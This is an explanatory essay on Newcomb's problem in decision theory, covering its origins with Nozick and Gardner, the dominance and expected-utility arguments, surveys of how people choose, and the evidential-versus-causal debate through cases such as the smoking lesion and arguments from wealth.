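# Newcomb's problem, one-boxing, and reasoning about one's own intentions and dispositions

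## What Newcomb's problem is

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. A person may take one box or two. Before she chooses, a being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has either put a million dollars in one of the boxes or left it empty, depending on what it expected her to do. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Martin Gardner introduced it to general readers in his *Scientific American* column in July 1973. He returned to it in March 1974 with *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, giving Nozick most of the column to answer readers' letters.

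The problem has lasted because two ordinary rules for choosing well give opposite answers to it. The story is fantastical, but realistic cases might exist. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a collection of essays, the philosopher Jack Spencer suggests that they might arise in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas (games in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did).

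### The boxes and the payoffs

In Newcomb's problem, there are two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. Nozick stipulates only that you know the first box holds $1,000. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) uses the now-common version, in which the first box is transparent and the second is opaque. Taking only the second box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing.

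A Predictor decides what goes into the opaque box. Nozick calls it "the Being" and lets the reader picture it as God or as a graduate student from another planet testing a theory of human psychology. The Predictor has often correctly predicted your choices and those of many other people in this situation. It puts in the million if it expects you to one-box and nothing if it expects you to two-box. You know all of this, and the Predictor knows that you know it.

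The order of events matters a great deal. The Predictor examines you (the graduate student measures the state of your brain), makes its prediction, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. You deliberate only after that, and then you choose. Spencer puts the prediction one day before the choice and Weber State University's *Newcomb's Paradox* puts it a week before, but the length of the gap makes no difference.

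| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box holds $1,000,000) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box is empty) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two arguments

The expected-utility argument supports taking only the opaque box. If you take both boxes, the Predictor has almost certainly foreseen it and left the opaque box empty, so you will get $1,000. If you take only the opaque box, the Predictor has almost certainly foreseen that too, and you will get $1,000,000.

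According to the dominance argument, you should take both boxes. One act dominates another if it does better whatever the state of the world. By the time you choose, the million is either in the box or it isn't. If it is there, two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 and one-boxing gets you $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing gets you $1,000 and one-boxing gets you nothing. Two-boxing therefore gets you $1,000 more in either case.

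In Gardner's column, Nozick printed a separate payoff table for each argument. For the dominance argument he used the columns above, full box and empty box. For the expected utility argument he rearranged the same four amounts under the headings "he predicts correctly" and "he predicts incorrectly". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 in the first column and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0, so neither act dominates the other. Whether one act dominates therefore depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and much of the dispute is about which division should guide the choice. Most philosophers who defend one-boxing rely on evidential decision theory (EDT), and most who defend two-boxing rely on causal decision theory (CDT).

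A two-boxer who accepts the dominance argument expects to find the opaque box empty and still thinks that taking both boxes is the right thing to do. Nozick gave this answer to the many correspondents of Gardner's who took the argument for an attempt to outwit the Predictor. They had pointed out that if the argument convinces you, the Predictor will have foreseen that and you will leave with $1,000. One reader, Stephen Weiss of West Virginia, tried to reconcile the two arguments by proposing that the first maximizes expectation and the second maximizes "correct decision". Nozick noted that this doesn't explain why the correct decision is not the one with the higher expectation.

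### Why the conditions are there

Small changes to the story make one of the arguments fail, which removes the puzzle. The problem therefore includes several conditions, some from Nozick's statement and some that later writers added.

The contents of the opaque box must be settled before you deliberate. If the Predictor filled the box after seeing your choice, you would be giving up a thousand dollars to get a million, and nobody would hesitate. Robert Heppe, one of the letter writers, thought Newcomb's case was equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly. Nozick did not accept the parallel as it stood. He argued that anyone who uses a clear case as a guide to an unclear one, including people on his own side, must also explain why the second case is less clear, and that the explanation must not rely on anything that could justify a different decision.

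Another reader, the physicist Mohan Kalelkar, questioned whether the box's contents are settled before somebody opens it. He wrote that in the two-slit experiment it is false to say that the electron went through one slit or the other, and that perhaps it is likewise false to say that the million is either in the box or not. Nozick replied by imagining that the far side of the box is transparent and that someone stares into it for a week before you choose. On Kalelkar's view, this should make the decision significantly different, but it doesn't seem to.

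Your choice also must not cause the prediction through backward causation, or change the box's contents through a trick such as a trapdoor that drops the million out when you touch the other box. Either would give one-boxing an ordinary causal advantage, and a two-boxer would have no reason to object to it. Several of Gardner's readers thought that a Predictor this good might force us to reconsider whether backward causation is impossible. Newcomb thought a variant of the problem posed a difficulty for them. Suppose the Predictor puts a slip of paper designating an integer into the box, and you get the million only if the integer is prime. Newcomb's objection was that your choice can't make a number prime. Nozick thought a believer in backward causation could reply that your choice affects what the Predictor wrote on the slip, not whether the designated number is prime.

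The two arguments conflict only if the Predictor is accurate enough. If it were right only half the time, whatever you did, one-boxing would be worth $500,000 on average and two-boxing $501,000, so both arguments would support taking both boxes. But the accuracy needed for a conflict is only slightly higher. Many of the letter writers calculated that they would prefer one box at any accuracy above 0.5005, assuming each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. The usual stories set the accuracy far higher, which makes the conflict vivid without changing its form.

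You play only once. If the game were repeated, one-boxing today would give the Predictor a reason to fill the box tomorrow, so even a two-boxer could give up $1,000 now to gain a million later. In Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's Problem*, where the Predictor is named Omega, Omega therefore never plays with the same person twice.

The problem assumes that only your own money is at stake. Otherwise, people can choose for reasons unrelated to either argument. In a letter to *Scientific American*, Isaac Asimov said he would take both boxes "without hesitation", because he considered two-boxing a gesture of defiance against an all-knowing God and a vote for free will, well worth the loss of a million dollars. That preference may be admirable, but it gives him something other than money to gain. Arbital's version rules out other outside considerations. The transparent box burns up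 if you leave it behind, so no one else can take it, and Omega adds a dollar's worth of clean electricity to the world economy for every dollar it uses, so your winnings come at nobody's expense. The political scientist William Riker suggested that the whole disagreement might come down to how much people value extra money. Nozick was unpersuaded, since two people could make identical choices among ordinary gambles and still disagree about the boxes.

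Finally, you can't hide behind a coin. If you chose at random the Predictor would have no settled choice to foresee, and its accuracy, on which the first argument rests, would be gone. Nozick therefore stipulates that if it expects you to base your choice on some random event, it leaves the opaque box empty. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, gets a similar result without a penalty. Let the Predictor foresee only the probability p with which you will one-box, and let it put in the million with that same probability. Your average winnings are then

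1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

Deciding by a fair coin flip wins $500,500 on average, halfway between what a sure two-boxer and a sure one-boxer get. Average winnings rise steadily with p, the probability of one-boxing, so randomizing doesn't avoid the problem. The two-boxer can still point out that the box is already full or already empty.

### A Predictor that cannot be wrong

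Nozick wrote that the Predictor is "almost certainly" right. Many people omit this qualification when they retell the problem, which changes it more than it seems to. If the Predictor is infallible, two of the four outcomes are impossible. Nobody can leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing, because both outcomes require a mistaken prediction. The dominance argument compares what you get with what you would have got by choosing otherwise with the same box contents, and one of those two outcomes is now impossible.

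Stipulating that the Predictor cannot be mistaken raises the question of whether you are choosing at all, even though it might seem to settle that you should pick the million from the two outcomes that are left. If such a Predictor examined you on Monday, only one act on Wednesday is consistent with what has already happened, and asking what you ought to do starts to look pointless. That is a dispute about free will, and one could settle it either way without learning which of the two arguments is sound when both acts are open. A Predictor that occasionally errs keeps all four outcomes possible.

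Some people object even to a nearly perfect Predictor. Aaronson describes a camp, to which he once belonged, that rejects the whole set-up as contradictory because if the Predictor existed, you would have no free will and so would not be making a choice. Nozick, in Gardner's column, found this argument hard to sustain, because what the Predictor predicts does appear to be a choice. He also distinguished predictability from determinism, which the argument conflates. A decision could be predictable without having been caused by earlier events, for instance if the Predictor could see the future. And events could follow strictly from the laws of nature but be unpredictable even in principle, if no procedure could compute what the laws imply. Neither point proves that choice is compatible with near-perfect prediction, but they do put the burden of proof on those who say it isn't.

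### One person, from the day before to the moment of choice

Much of the confusion about Newcomb's problem comes from treating several words as interchangeable, as ordinary speech often does, when they refer to different things here. Suppose the Predictor will examine a woman called Ruth on Monday, and on Tuesday will either fill the opaque box or leave it empty. On Wednesday she will stand in front of the two boxes.

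On Sunday morning Ruth has never heard of the game. There is still a fact about what she would do if she faced the boxes and understood the rules, just as there is a fact about whether she would return a lost wallet. Her *disposition* is a standing fact about how she would choose in a given situation, whether or not she has thought about it. She may be wrong about her disposition, and it can change.

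On Sunday evening a friend explains the rules, and Ruth decides to take only the opaque box. She now has an *intention*, meaning that she is settled on doing something later. People confuse intentions with dispositions because the two usually agree. But Ruth may sincerely intend to one-box and still be disposed to two-box, if she is the kind of person who, on Wednesday, will look at the thousand dollars, run through the dominance argument and take both boxes. A competent Predictor will then leave the opaque box empty, because it forecasts what she will do on Wednesday.

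Some of the readers who wrote to Gardner said that if the prediction came after they had started thinking about the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that the Predictor could detect this. Some of them hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both boxes. Nozick commented that they underestimated the Predictor.

If Ruth doubts her own resolve, she might try *binding*, which means fixing her act in advance so that she has no decision left to make. She could give a notary irrevocable instructions to collect the opaque box alone, and stay at home on Wednesday. A bet with her friend that she will one-box would change the payoffs, but it would not be binding in this sense because she would still have to decide.

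A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each observation Ruth might make. In the standard problem, she sees the same thing on Wednesday whatever the Predictor predicted, so her policy specifies only one act. If the opaque box were transparent, her policy would have to specify one act for seeing the million and one for seeing an empty box.

On Wednesday she takes one box or both, and this choice is her *act*. The act and what the Predictor did on Tuesday together determine how much money she gets. Her intention on Sunday affects the amount only if it influenced the prediction or influences the act.

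### How people divide

Nozick sorted the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* from readers who had tried to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking two. Five recommended some form of cheating, including one who imagined a numerologist bringing in a device to scan the boxes. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that the Predictor cannot exist because assuming that it does leads to a contradiction. These readers chose to write in, so their views may not be representative.

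Professional philosophers lean the other way, toward two-boxing. In the 2020 survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran and describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), 39.0% of the 1,071 respondents who answered the question favoured two boxes, 31.2% favoured one, and 30.8% came under "other", according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Another 714, or 40% of the sample, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Specialists favoured two-boxing by a much wider margin. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which breaks down the answers by field, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one. Careful study may favour two-boxing, or the field may attract and train people who already favour it, but the survey results don't show which.

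Psychologists have tried the problem on people with no stake in the debate. Their main worry has been that participants might suspect backward causation, which would make one-boxing a sensible response to a different problem. To address this, Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, replaced the Predictor with a fictitious computer program that predicted each participant's choice from an existing database. Of 40 participants, 26 (65%) took one box and 14 took both. Shafir and Tversky saw no good reason to one-box under these conditions and attributed the majority's choice to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though their choice could affect the contents without believing that it could. In doing so, they assumed that two-boxing is right, which is the point in dispute. A one-boxer would say that the majority responded sensibly to strong evidence.

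The more recent *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives reason to doubt that there is a stable majority to explain. Its two experiments used a game show that offers a contestant $1,000, with a million already in her bank account if a machine had predicted that she would refuse the thousand. In the first experiment 84.8% refused it, which corresponds to one-boxing. In the second 66.3% took it. For the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying that the machine gathers its information before the show, asked comprehension questions about mistaken predictions as well as correct ones, and recruited from a different website. They suspect that the questions caused most of the shift, since Shafir and Tversky had also described how their program made its predictions and still found a majority for one box. The experiments can't confirm this, because all three changes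 were made at once. The samples were also small, 99 people and 92, after the researchers excluded about 71% of participants in each experiment, many of them for failing attention and comprehension checks.

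## The evidential case for one-boxing and the causal reply

Evidential and causal decision theory have a lot in common. To rate an act on either theory, you take every state the world might be in, multiply the value of doing the act in that state by a probability, and add up the results. The theories differ over which probability to use. Let A be an act, K a state of the world, and u(A, K) the value of the outcome if you do A and K holds. The philosopher Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defines the evidential value V and the causal value U of an act as follows, with each sum running over all the states:

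V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A, K)

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

P(K | A) is how likely you think K is given that you do A, and P(K) is how likely you think K is. An evidentialist (someone who follows EDT) therefore treats her own act as evidence about the state of the world, while a causalist (someone who follows CDT) does not. The formula for U works only with states that the act can't influence, and much of the dispute is about that restriction.

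### The two calculations

Suppose the Predictor's accuracy R is 0.99 and each dollar is worth as much to you as the last. The evidential values are

one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

so an evidentialist takes one box. A causalist needs only her credence (her degree of belief) that the opaque box is full. Call it q. The causal values are

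one-boxing: $1,000,000q

two-boxing: $1,001,000q + $1,000(1 − q) = $1,000,000q + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever q is. The causalist can take the Predictor's record into account and still get this result. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, she should set q at 0.01, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. So both theories value two-boxing at $11,000 for her, but an evidentialist values one-boxing at $990,000 and a causalist at $10,000.

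EDT does not need anything like 99% accuracy to favour one box. Let a be the probability that the opaque box is full given that you one-box, and b the probability that it is full given that you two-box. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000a and two-boxing $1,000,000b + $1,000, so one-boxing is better when a − b > 0.001. If the Predictor is equally accurate about both choices, a = R and b = 1 − R, and the condition becomes

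2R − 1 > 0.001, or R > 0.5005,

which is the figure that many of Gardner's correspondents reached.

The calculation depends on the gap between a and b, and a Predictor's success rate can be a poor measure of that gap. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with noticing that the Predictor can be right about 90% of the people it expects to one-box without having foreseen 90% of the one-boxers. Suppose there are 1,000 players. The Predictor expects 10 to one-box, and 9 of them do. It expects the other 990 to two-box, but 99 of them one-box. Its forecasts are right 90% of the time, but it foresaw only 9 of the 108 one-boxers. One-boxers win about $83,000 on average, and two-boxers about $2,100. EDT still favours one-boxing, but by much less than one might expect from the 90% success rate.

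### Which states to use

An evidentialist gets the same expected values however she divides up the possibilities. If she replaces "full" and "empty" with "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", she still gets $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. A causalist's results depend on the division she uses. The prediction has a 0.99 chance of being right whichever choice she makes, so if she puts "right" and "wrong" into the formula for U, she gets the evidential figures and one-boxing wins. She therefore needs a reason to disallow this division.

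Her reason is that you partly control whether the prediction is right. If the Predictor expected you to one-box, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. So you can treat the contents of the box as part of a fixed background when you compare your options, but not whether the prediction is right. The philosopher David Lewis turned this into a general rule, which Wells adopts. Each state should be a complete account of how the things you care about do and don't depend causally on what you do now. You can't control which of these accounts is true.

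Evidentialists also need some restriction on dominance arguments. Suppose you enjoy smoking and divide the possibilities into getting cancer and not getting it. You do better by smoking in either case, so smoking dominates. This is a bad argument because smoking makes cancer more likely. To rule out such arguments, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts.

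Independence can be probabilistic or causal, though, and the cancer example lacks both kinds. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are causally independent of your choice but not probabilistically independent of it. Many readers who wrote to Gardner argued that dominance reasoning requires probabilistic independence, in which case the argument for two-boxing fails. Nozick had stated and rejected the same position in his original essay. He concluded that an act can undermine a dominance argument only if it influences the state, rather than just changing our estimate of it.

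Causalists can make their case without a table. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes an argument about an imaginary friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise you to take both boxes. You don't need a real friend to tell you this, because you already know what she would say.

An evidentialist agrees that she would take both boxes if she had looked. But she hasn't looked, and until she does, her choice is evidence about the contents. This position is consistent, but Wells points out an odd consequence. If the Predictor is 90% accurate, an evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking in the box before she chooses, because she knows that if she looks she will take both.

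### The father and the smoking lesion

Nozick supported his insistence on influence with a story about a man choosing a career. The man knows that either S or T is his father, but not which. S died of a painful hereditary disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and any child of his will have inherited it. T didn't carry the gene for it. According to a well-confirmed theory, anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency toward scholarly behaviour. S had this tendency, but neither T nor the man's mother did. The man is deciding between graduate school and professional baseball. He would be somewhat happier as an academic, whether or not he dies young. But he reasons that going to graduate school would be a sign that S is his father, so he chooses baseball.

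Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice gives everyone, even him, some evidence about who his father is, but it can't change who his father is. If he would be happier as an academic whoever his father is, he has given up something he wanted and gained nothing.

The *smoking lesion* is a better-known case of the same kind. Schmidtz and Wright present it as a hypothesis of Fisher's (the statistician Ronald Fisher), on which smoking does not cause cancer, but a defective gene causes both. Other versions have a lesion in place of the gene. To put figures on it, imagine that the gene always leads to cancer and that nothing else does. Imagine also that 20% of smokers carry it, against 2% of non-smokers. Avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000 to you, and the pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000. The evidential values are then

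smoking: 0.80 × $1,001,000 + 0.20 × $1,000 = $801,000

not smoking: 0.98 × $1,000,000 + 0.02 × $0 = $980,000

and EDT seems to favour giving up cigarettes. On CDT, if q is your credence that you don't carry the gene, not smoking is worth $1,000,000q and smoking $1,000,000q + $1,000. These are the expressions from Newcomb's problem, and the payoffs are the same too. The evidential threshold also carries over, so an evidentialist who reasons this way gives up smoking whenever the gene is more than 0.1 percentage points more common among smokers. She forgoes a harmless pleasure in order to receive good news about her genes.

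Neither case refutes EDT outright. Many evidentialists answer with the "tickle defence", which says that noticing your craving already gives you the bad news, so you learn nothing more from lighting up. One can also smoke and still one-box, as followers of functional decision theory do. Nozick's own rule about parallel cases also requires him to explain why so many people who find the baseball player's reasoning absurd find one-boxing sensible. But the two stories do show that a correlation between an act and a good outcome isn't always a reason for the act.

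People who one-box may also have a causal reason for it. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents, but only the opaque box if they couldn't rule influence out. The amounts make this a demanding standard. Let c be your credence that your choice somehow determines what is in the box. If it does, one-boxing gains you $999,000. If it doesn't, one-boxing costs you $1,000. One-boxing then has the higher causal value when

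999,000c > 1,000(1 − c), or c > 0.001.

Even a convinced causalist should take one box if she thinks the chance of backward causation or a hidden trapdoor is greater than one in a thousand.

### Why one-boxers are rich

The most popular argument for one-boxing appeals to results. If two-boxers are so smart, one-boxers ask, why aren't they rich? Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012. It goes roughly like this:

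1. One-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that it does.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So anyone who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem is choosing the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to one-box.

Causalists accept the premises. At 90% accuracy, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, which can be calculated without running the experiment. The problem is the step from 4 to the conclusion. One could fill the gap by adding the premise that the rational choice is the one with the highest average return. But as Wells points out, that average return is the evidential value V, so the added premise is EDT itself. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Evidentialists end up richer than causalists, and the proposed explanation is that evidentialists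 choose well and causalists choose badly.

Causalists explain one-boxers' greater winnings differently. Allan Gibbard and William Harper wrote in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards the irrational behaviour he predicts, irrational people will get rich. Lewis quoted them approvingly in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) and added that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had by the time they chose. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) reports that James Joyce defended two-boxing along similar lines in 1999. On this view, a causalist makes the best of her situation given what is already in the box, and an evidentialist doesn't.

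Lewis asked whether this reply answers one-boxers or only restates the view that two-boxing is rational. He had hoped everyone could at least agree that a predictor might reward irrationality, whatever irrationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a Predictor that puts in the million only when it expects the choice that is irrational by evidentialist standards. The story contradicts itself. If one-boxing were the irrational choice, it would almost guarantee a million, which would make it rational by those standards. The same goes for two-boxing. If the two choices were tied, neither would be irrational, so there would never be a million, and two-boxing would be $1,000 ahead, breaking the tie.

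An evidentialist therefore can never be in the two-boxer's position of knowing, as she chooses, that the choice she considers irrational is the one that pays. That asymmetry gives one-boxers a consistent reason to reject the moral that Gibbard and Harper drew. Lewis called the dispute a standoff. The two sides can go on disagreeing about how much, if anything, the one-boxers' wealth proves.

### Equal opportunities

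Wells tries to break the standoff with a case he calls Bluecomb. There are the same two boxes, but an observer looked at you yesterday and put in the million if it judged that you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much richer but is choosing badly, because he leaves $1,000 behind every time. Green couldn't have done any better. Now suppose that in Newcomb's problem the Predictor uses a brain scan to look for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells thinks one-boxers are rich for the same reason Blue is. People with that property usually get to choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while everyone else usually chooses between nothing and $1,000.

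Wells grants that the two cases differ. Blue knows his own eye colour, so his choice gives him no evidence about what is in the box, and an evidentialist would take both boxes in Bluecomb. In Newcomb's problem you don't know whether you have the neural property, and your choice is good evidence about it. An evidentialist will say that this difference is what matters. Bluecomb shows that people can be rich for reasons unrelated to how well they chose, but it is harder to say whether one-boxers are such people.

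A dialogue by Dmitri Gallow helps to locate the disagreement. In it a one-boxer and a two-boxer argue over coffee about whose winnings it is fair to compare, and Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, has them work out a formula on napkins. They imagine doing act A over and over, in a long run where each state comes up as often as it does for people who do act B. The average return is Σ P(K | B) · u(A, K). With R = 0.99 and the usual amounts, the four averages are:

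| | Box full 99% of the time, as it is for one-boxers | Box full 1% of the time, as it is for two-boxers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

The one-boxer compares the top left figure with the bottom right, because those are the averages that one-boxers and two-boxers get. The two-boxer says that a fair comparison uses two figures from the same column, and both have the arithmetic right. The two-boxer in the dialogue eventually gives up this formulation too, and decides that a rational person is one who creates wealth over the long run, which is different from ending up with a lot of it.

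Ahmed agrees that two-boxing is best given what is in the box. But he says this "looks beside the point", since people who pay attention to such things consistently end up poorer than people who don't (*Evidence, Decision and Causality*, 2014, quoted in Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*). Schwarz thinks it is the whole point, because practical rationality is about making the best choice in the situation you are actually in.

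Ahmed (2019) later tried to show, in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, that two-boxers did have an opportunity to get the million. The paper borrows a type of thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt introduced to the free will debate. A neurosurgeon named Black has put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a neural pattern that must occur before Jones can choose to vote for McCain. If the pattern appears, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. It never appears, so Black does nothing, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Advocates of these cases typically say that Jones nevertheless had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

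Ahmed replaces the voting machine with one that pays out money. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing. But if the chip detects the pattern that always precedes a choice to press M, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M is one-boxing. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Nothing was stopping him from pressing M, so he had the opportunity. Black had made sure that Jones couldn't press M without getting the million, just as he had made sure that Jones couldn't vote for McCain. If Jones could have pressed M, and couldn't have pressed it without getting the million, then he could have got the million.

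A two-boxer can reply to this argument by denying that Black took away any opportunity in the voting case. She can also raise an objection that Ahmed discusses, that Jones couldn't have pressed M because his brain never showed the pattern that has to come first. And the argument depends on the fact that anyone who presses M gets the million. But an ordinary Predictor is sometimes wrong about one-boxers, so a person facing it does have an opportunity to one-box and get nothing, and Ahmed's reasoning doesn't apply directly to her.

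### Cases in which evidentialists are poorer

If average wealth is a test of rationality, it should apply to evidentialists too. Schwarz argues against them with a betting case that Frank Arntzenius proposed in 2008. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. If you hear that it will, you would rather win $2 on the Red Sox than $1 on the Yankees. If you hear that it won't, you would rather lose $1 on the Red Sox than $2 on the Yankees. So an evidentialist always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a causalist always bets on the Yankees and makes an average of 70 cents.

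Ahmed answers that a return has to be foreseeable from the evidence you have when you choose. Once you know that your bet will win, the Red Sox are the better bet. Schwarz replies that anyone who judges a decision rule by its expected payoff given the agent's evidence, including the act itself, is using EDT to judge it. He would compare only people with the same amount of money in front of them, but he admits that he can't justify this to someone who doesn't already think like a causalist. He thinks arguments from wealth beg the question whichever side uses them.

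Wells is more optimistic. He thinks such arguments are sound when everyone has the same opportunities, and he designed a case to meet that condition. A box contains either a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and a fair coin has settled which. You can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether you will pay, and then sets a light:

- If the box holds the check and the predictor expects you to take it for free, it turns the light on.
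- If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects you to pay, it turns the light off.
- In the other two cases it tosses a coin to decide.

You may look at the light before choosing, or you may pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If you pay for the box, the predictor must have expected that, and the light can be on only if the box holds the check, so you make $3,000. If you take the box for free, it has a one in three chance of holding the invoice, and your expected gain is ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000, or about $2,667. So an evidentialist pays for the box. If the light is off, paying has an expected loss of about $3,667 and not paying has a certain loss of $4,000, so she pays again. But before looking, she can see that paying for the box loses $2,000 on average, while taking it for free gains $1,000. She therefore spends $2,000 to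 avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average. Neither agent had more checks in front of her than the other. Wells sees no way for EDT to avoid this result and gives up the theory.

Ahmed replied in 2020, in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, that Wells hadn't described a decision problem in which Wells's main claim is true. Ahmed thinks Wells could mean any of four problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in all four. He also offers a case in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists but do worse. As Weatherson explains the complaint, the two people in Wells's story start with different evidence. The evidentialist knows she will reason as an evidentialist after she sees the light, and the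 causalist knows she won't, so they don't face the same choice at the first stage.

Weatherson doubts that this helps. In Newcomb's problem the causalist expects an empty box and the evidentialist expects a full one, so they have different beliefs about their situation there too. If such a difference makes a comparison of wealth unfair, the original argument for one-boxing is also unfair. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who uses the argument against CDT but rejects it when Wells uses it against EDT.

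To avoid the complaint altogether, Weatherson built a game in which everyone has the same beliefs at the point where the theories diverge. A player sees how a fair coin landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon then tries to guess how the coin landed. The demon hasn't seen the coin, but it has already predicted the player's strategy almost perfectly. The player's payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
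| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin landed heads, player announces "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Coin landed heads, player announces "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Coin landed tails, player announces "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Coin landed tails, player announces "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should announce "up". After tails, an evidentialist announces "down". The demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails, which gets her 44. If she announced "up", the demon would have foreseen that too and would guess at random, so she would expect only 34. But her announcements reveal how the coin landed, and she averages 42 across heads and tails. On some versions of CDT, the player should announce "up" after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing about the coin, and she averages 127.

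Much of that 127 comes from the 400 in the top row. If the 400 were less than 60, the evidentialist would be richer. Yet that payoff doesn't affect what either theory recommends after tails, the only point where they disagree. Weatherson therefore takes the game to show that evidentialists can't coherently use the argument from wealth, because which theory looks better depends on a number that neither uses. He doesn't treat the game as a reason to prefer those versions of CDT.

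### An offer that costs causalists money

Two-boxers can dismiss being poorer in Newcomb's problem partly because they never lose money. They leave with at least $1,000, and they wouldn't pay more than that to play because they expect the opaque box to be empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which a causalist pays to play and foreseeably loses money.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would *not* buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box you buy has only a 25% chance of containing money, so your expected return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An evidentialist therefore declines and loses nothing.

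A causalist will buy one of the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be her credences that the seller expected her to buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ her credence that the seller expected her to buy neither. Box 1 contains money unless the seller expected her to buy it, so the probability that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. The causal value of buying that box is at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, which is better than declining. This reasoning has some merit, since at least one of the boxes does contain $3. But as soon as she has paid, she will think her box is probably empty and wish she had bought the other one.

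Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A causalist knows that she would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and should expect to lose $0.25, so she pays the $0.20. She could have kept all her money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. This one has the same structure as Wells's case against EDT, where the evidentialist pays to stop herself from making a later choice that she can already see is bad. A causalist who rejects EDT because of Wells's case needs to explain why this one doesn't count against CDT.

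Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several possible causalist replies, including that no one could predict causalists well enough. They point out that the seller needs only to do better than chance. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by filling the boxes with an amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). People are bad at being unpredictable even when predictability makes them lose. One online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

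The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't foresee how it lands, the chosen box is full half the time, and the buyer makes $0.50 on average. But a causalist never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box she thinks more likely to be full, so CDT alone doesn't require her to toss one. The seller can also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing a coin would then cause a loss, so a causalist would go back to choosing a box herself.

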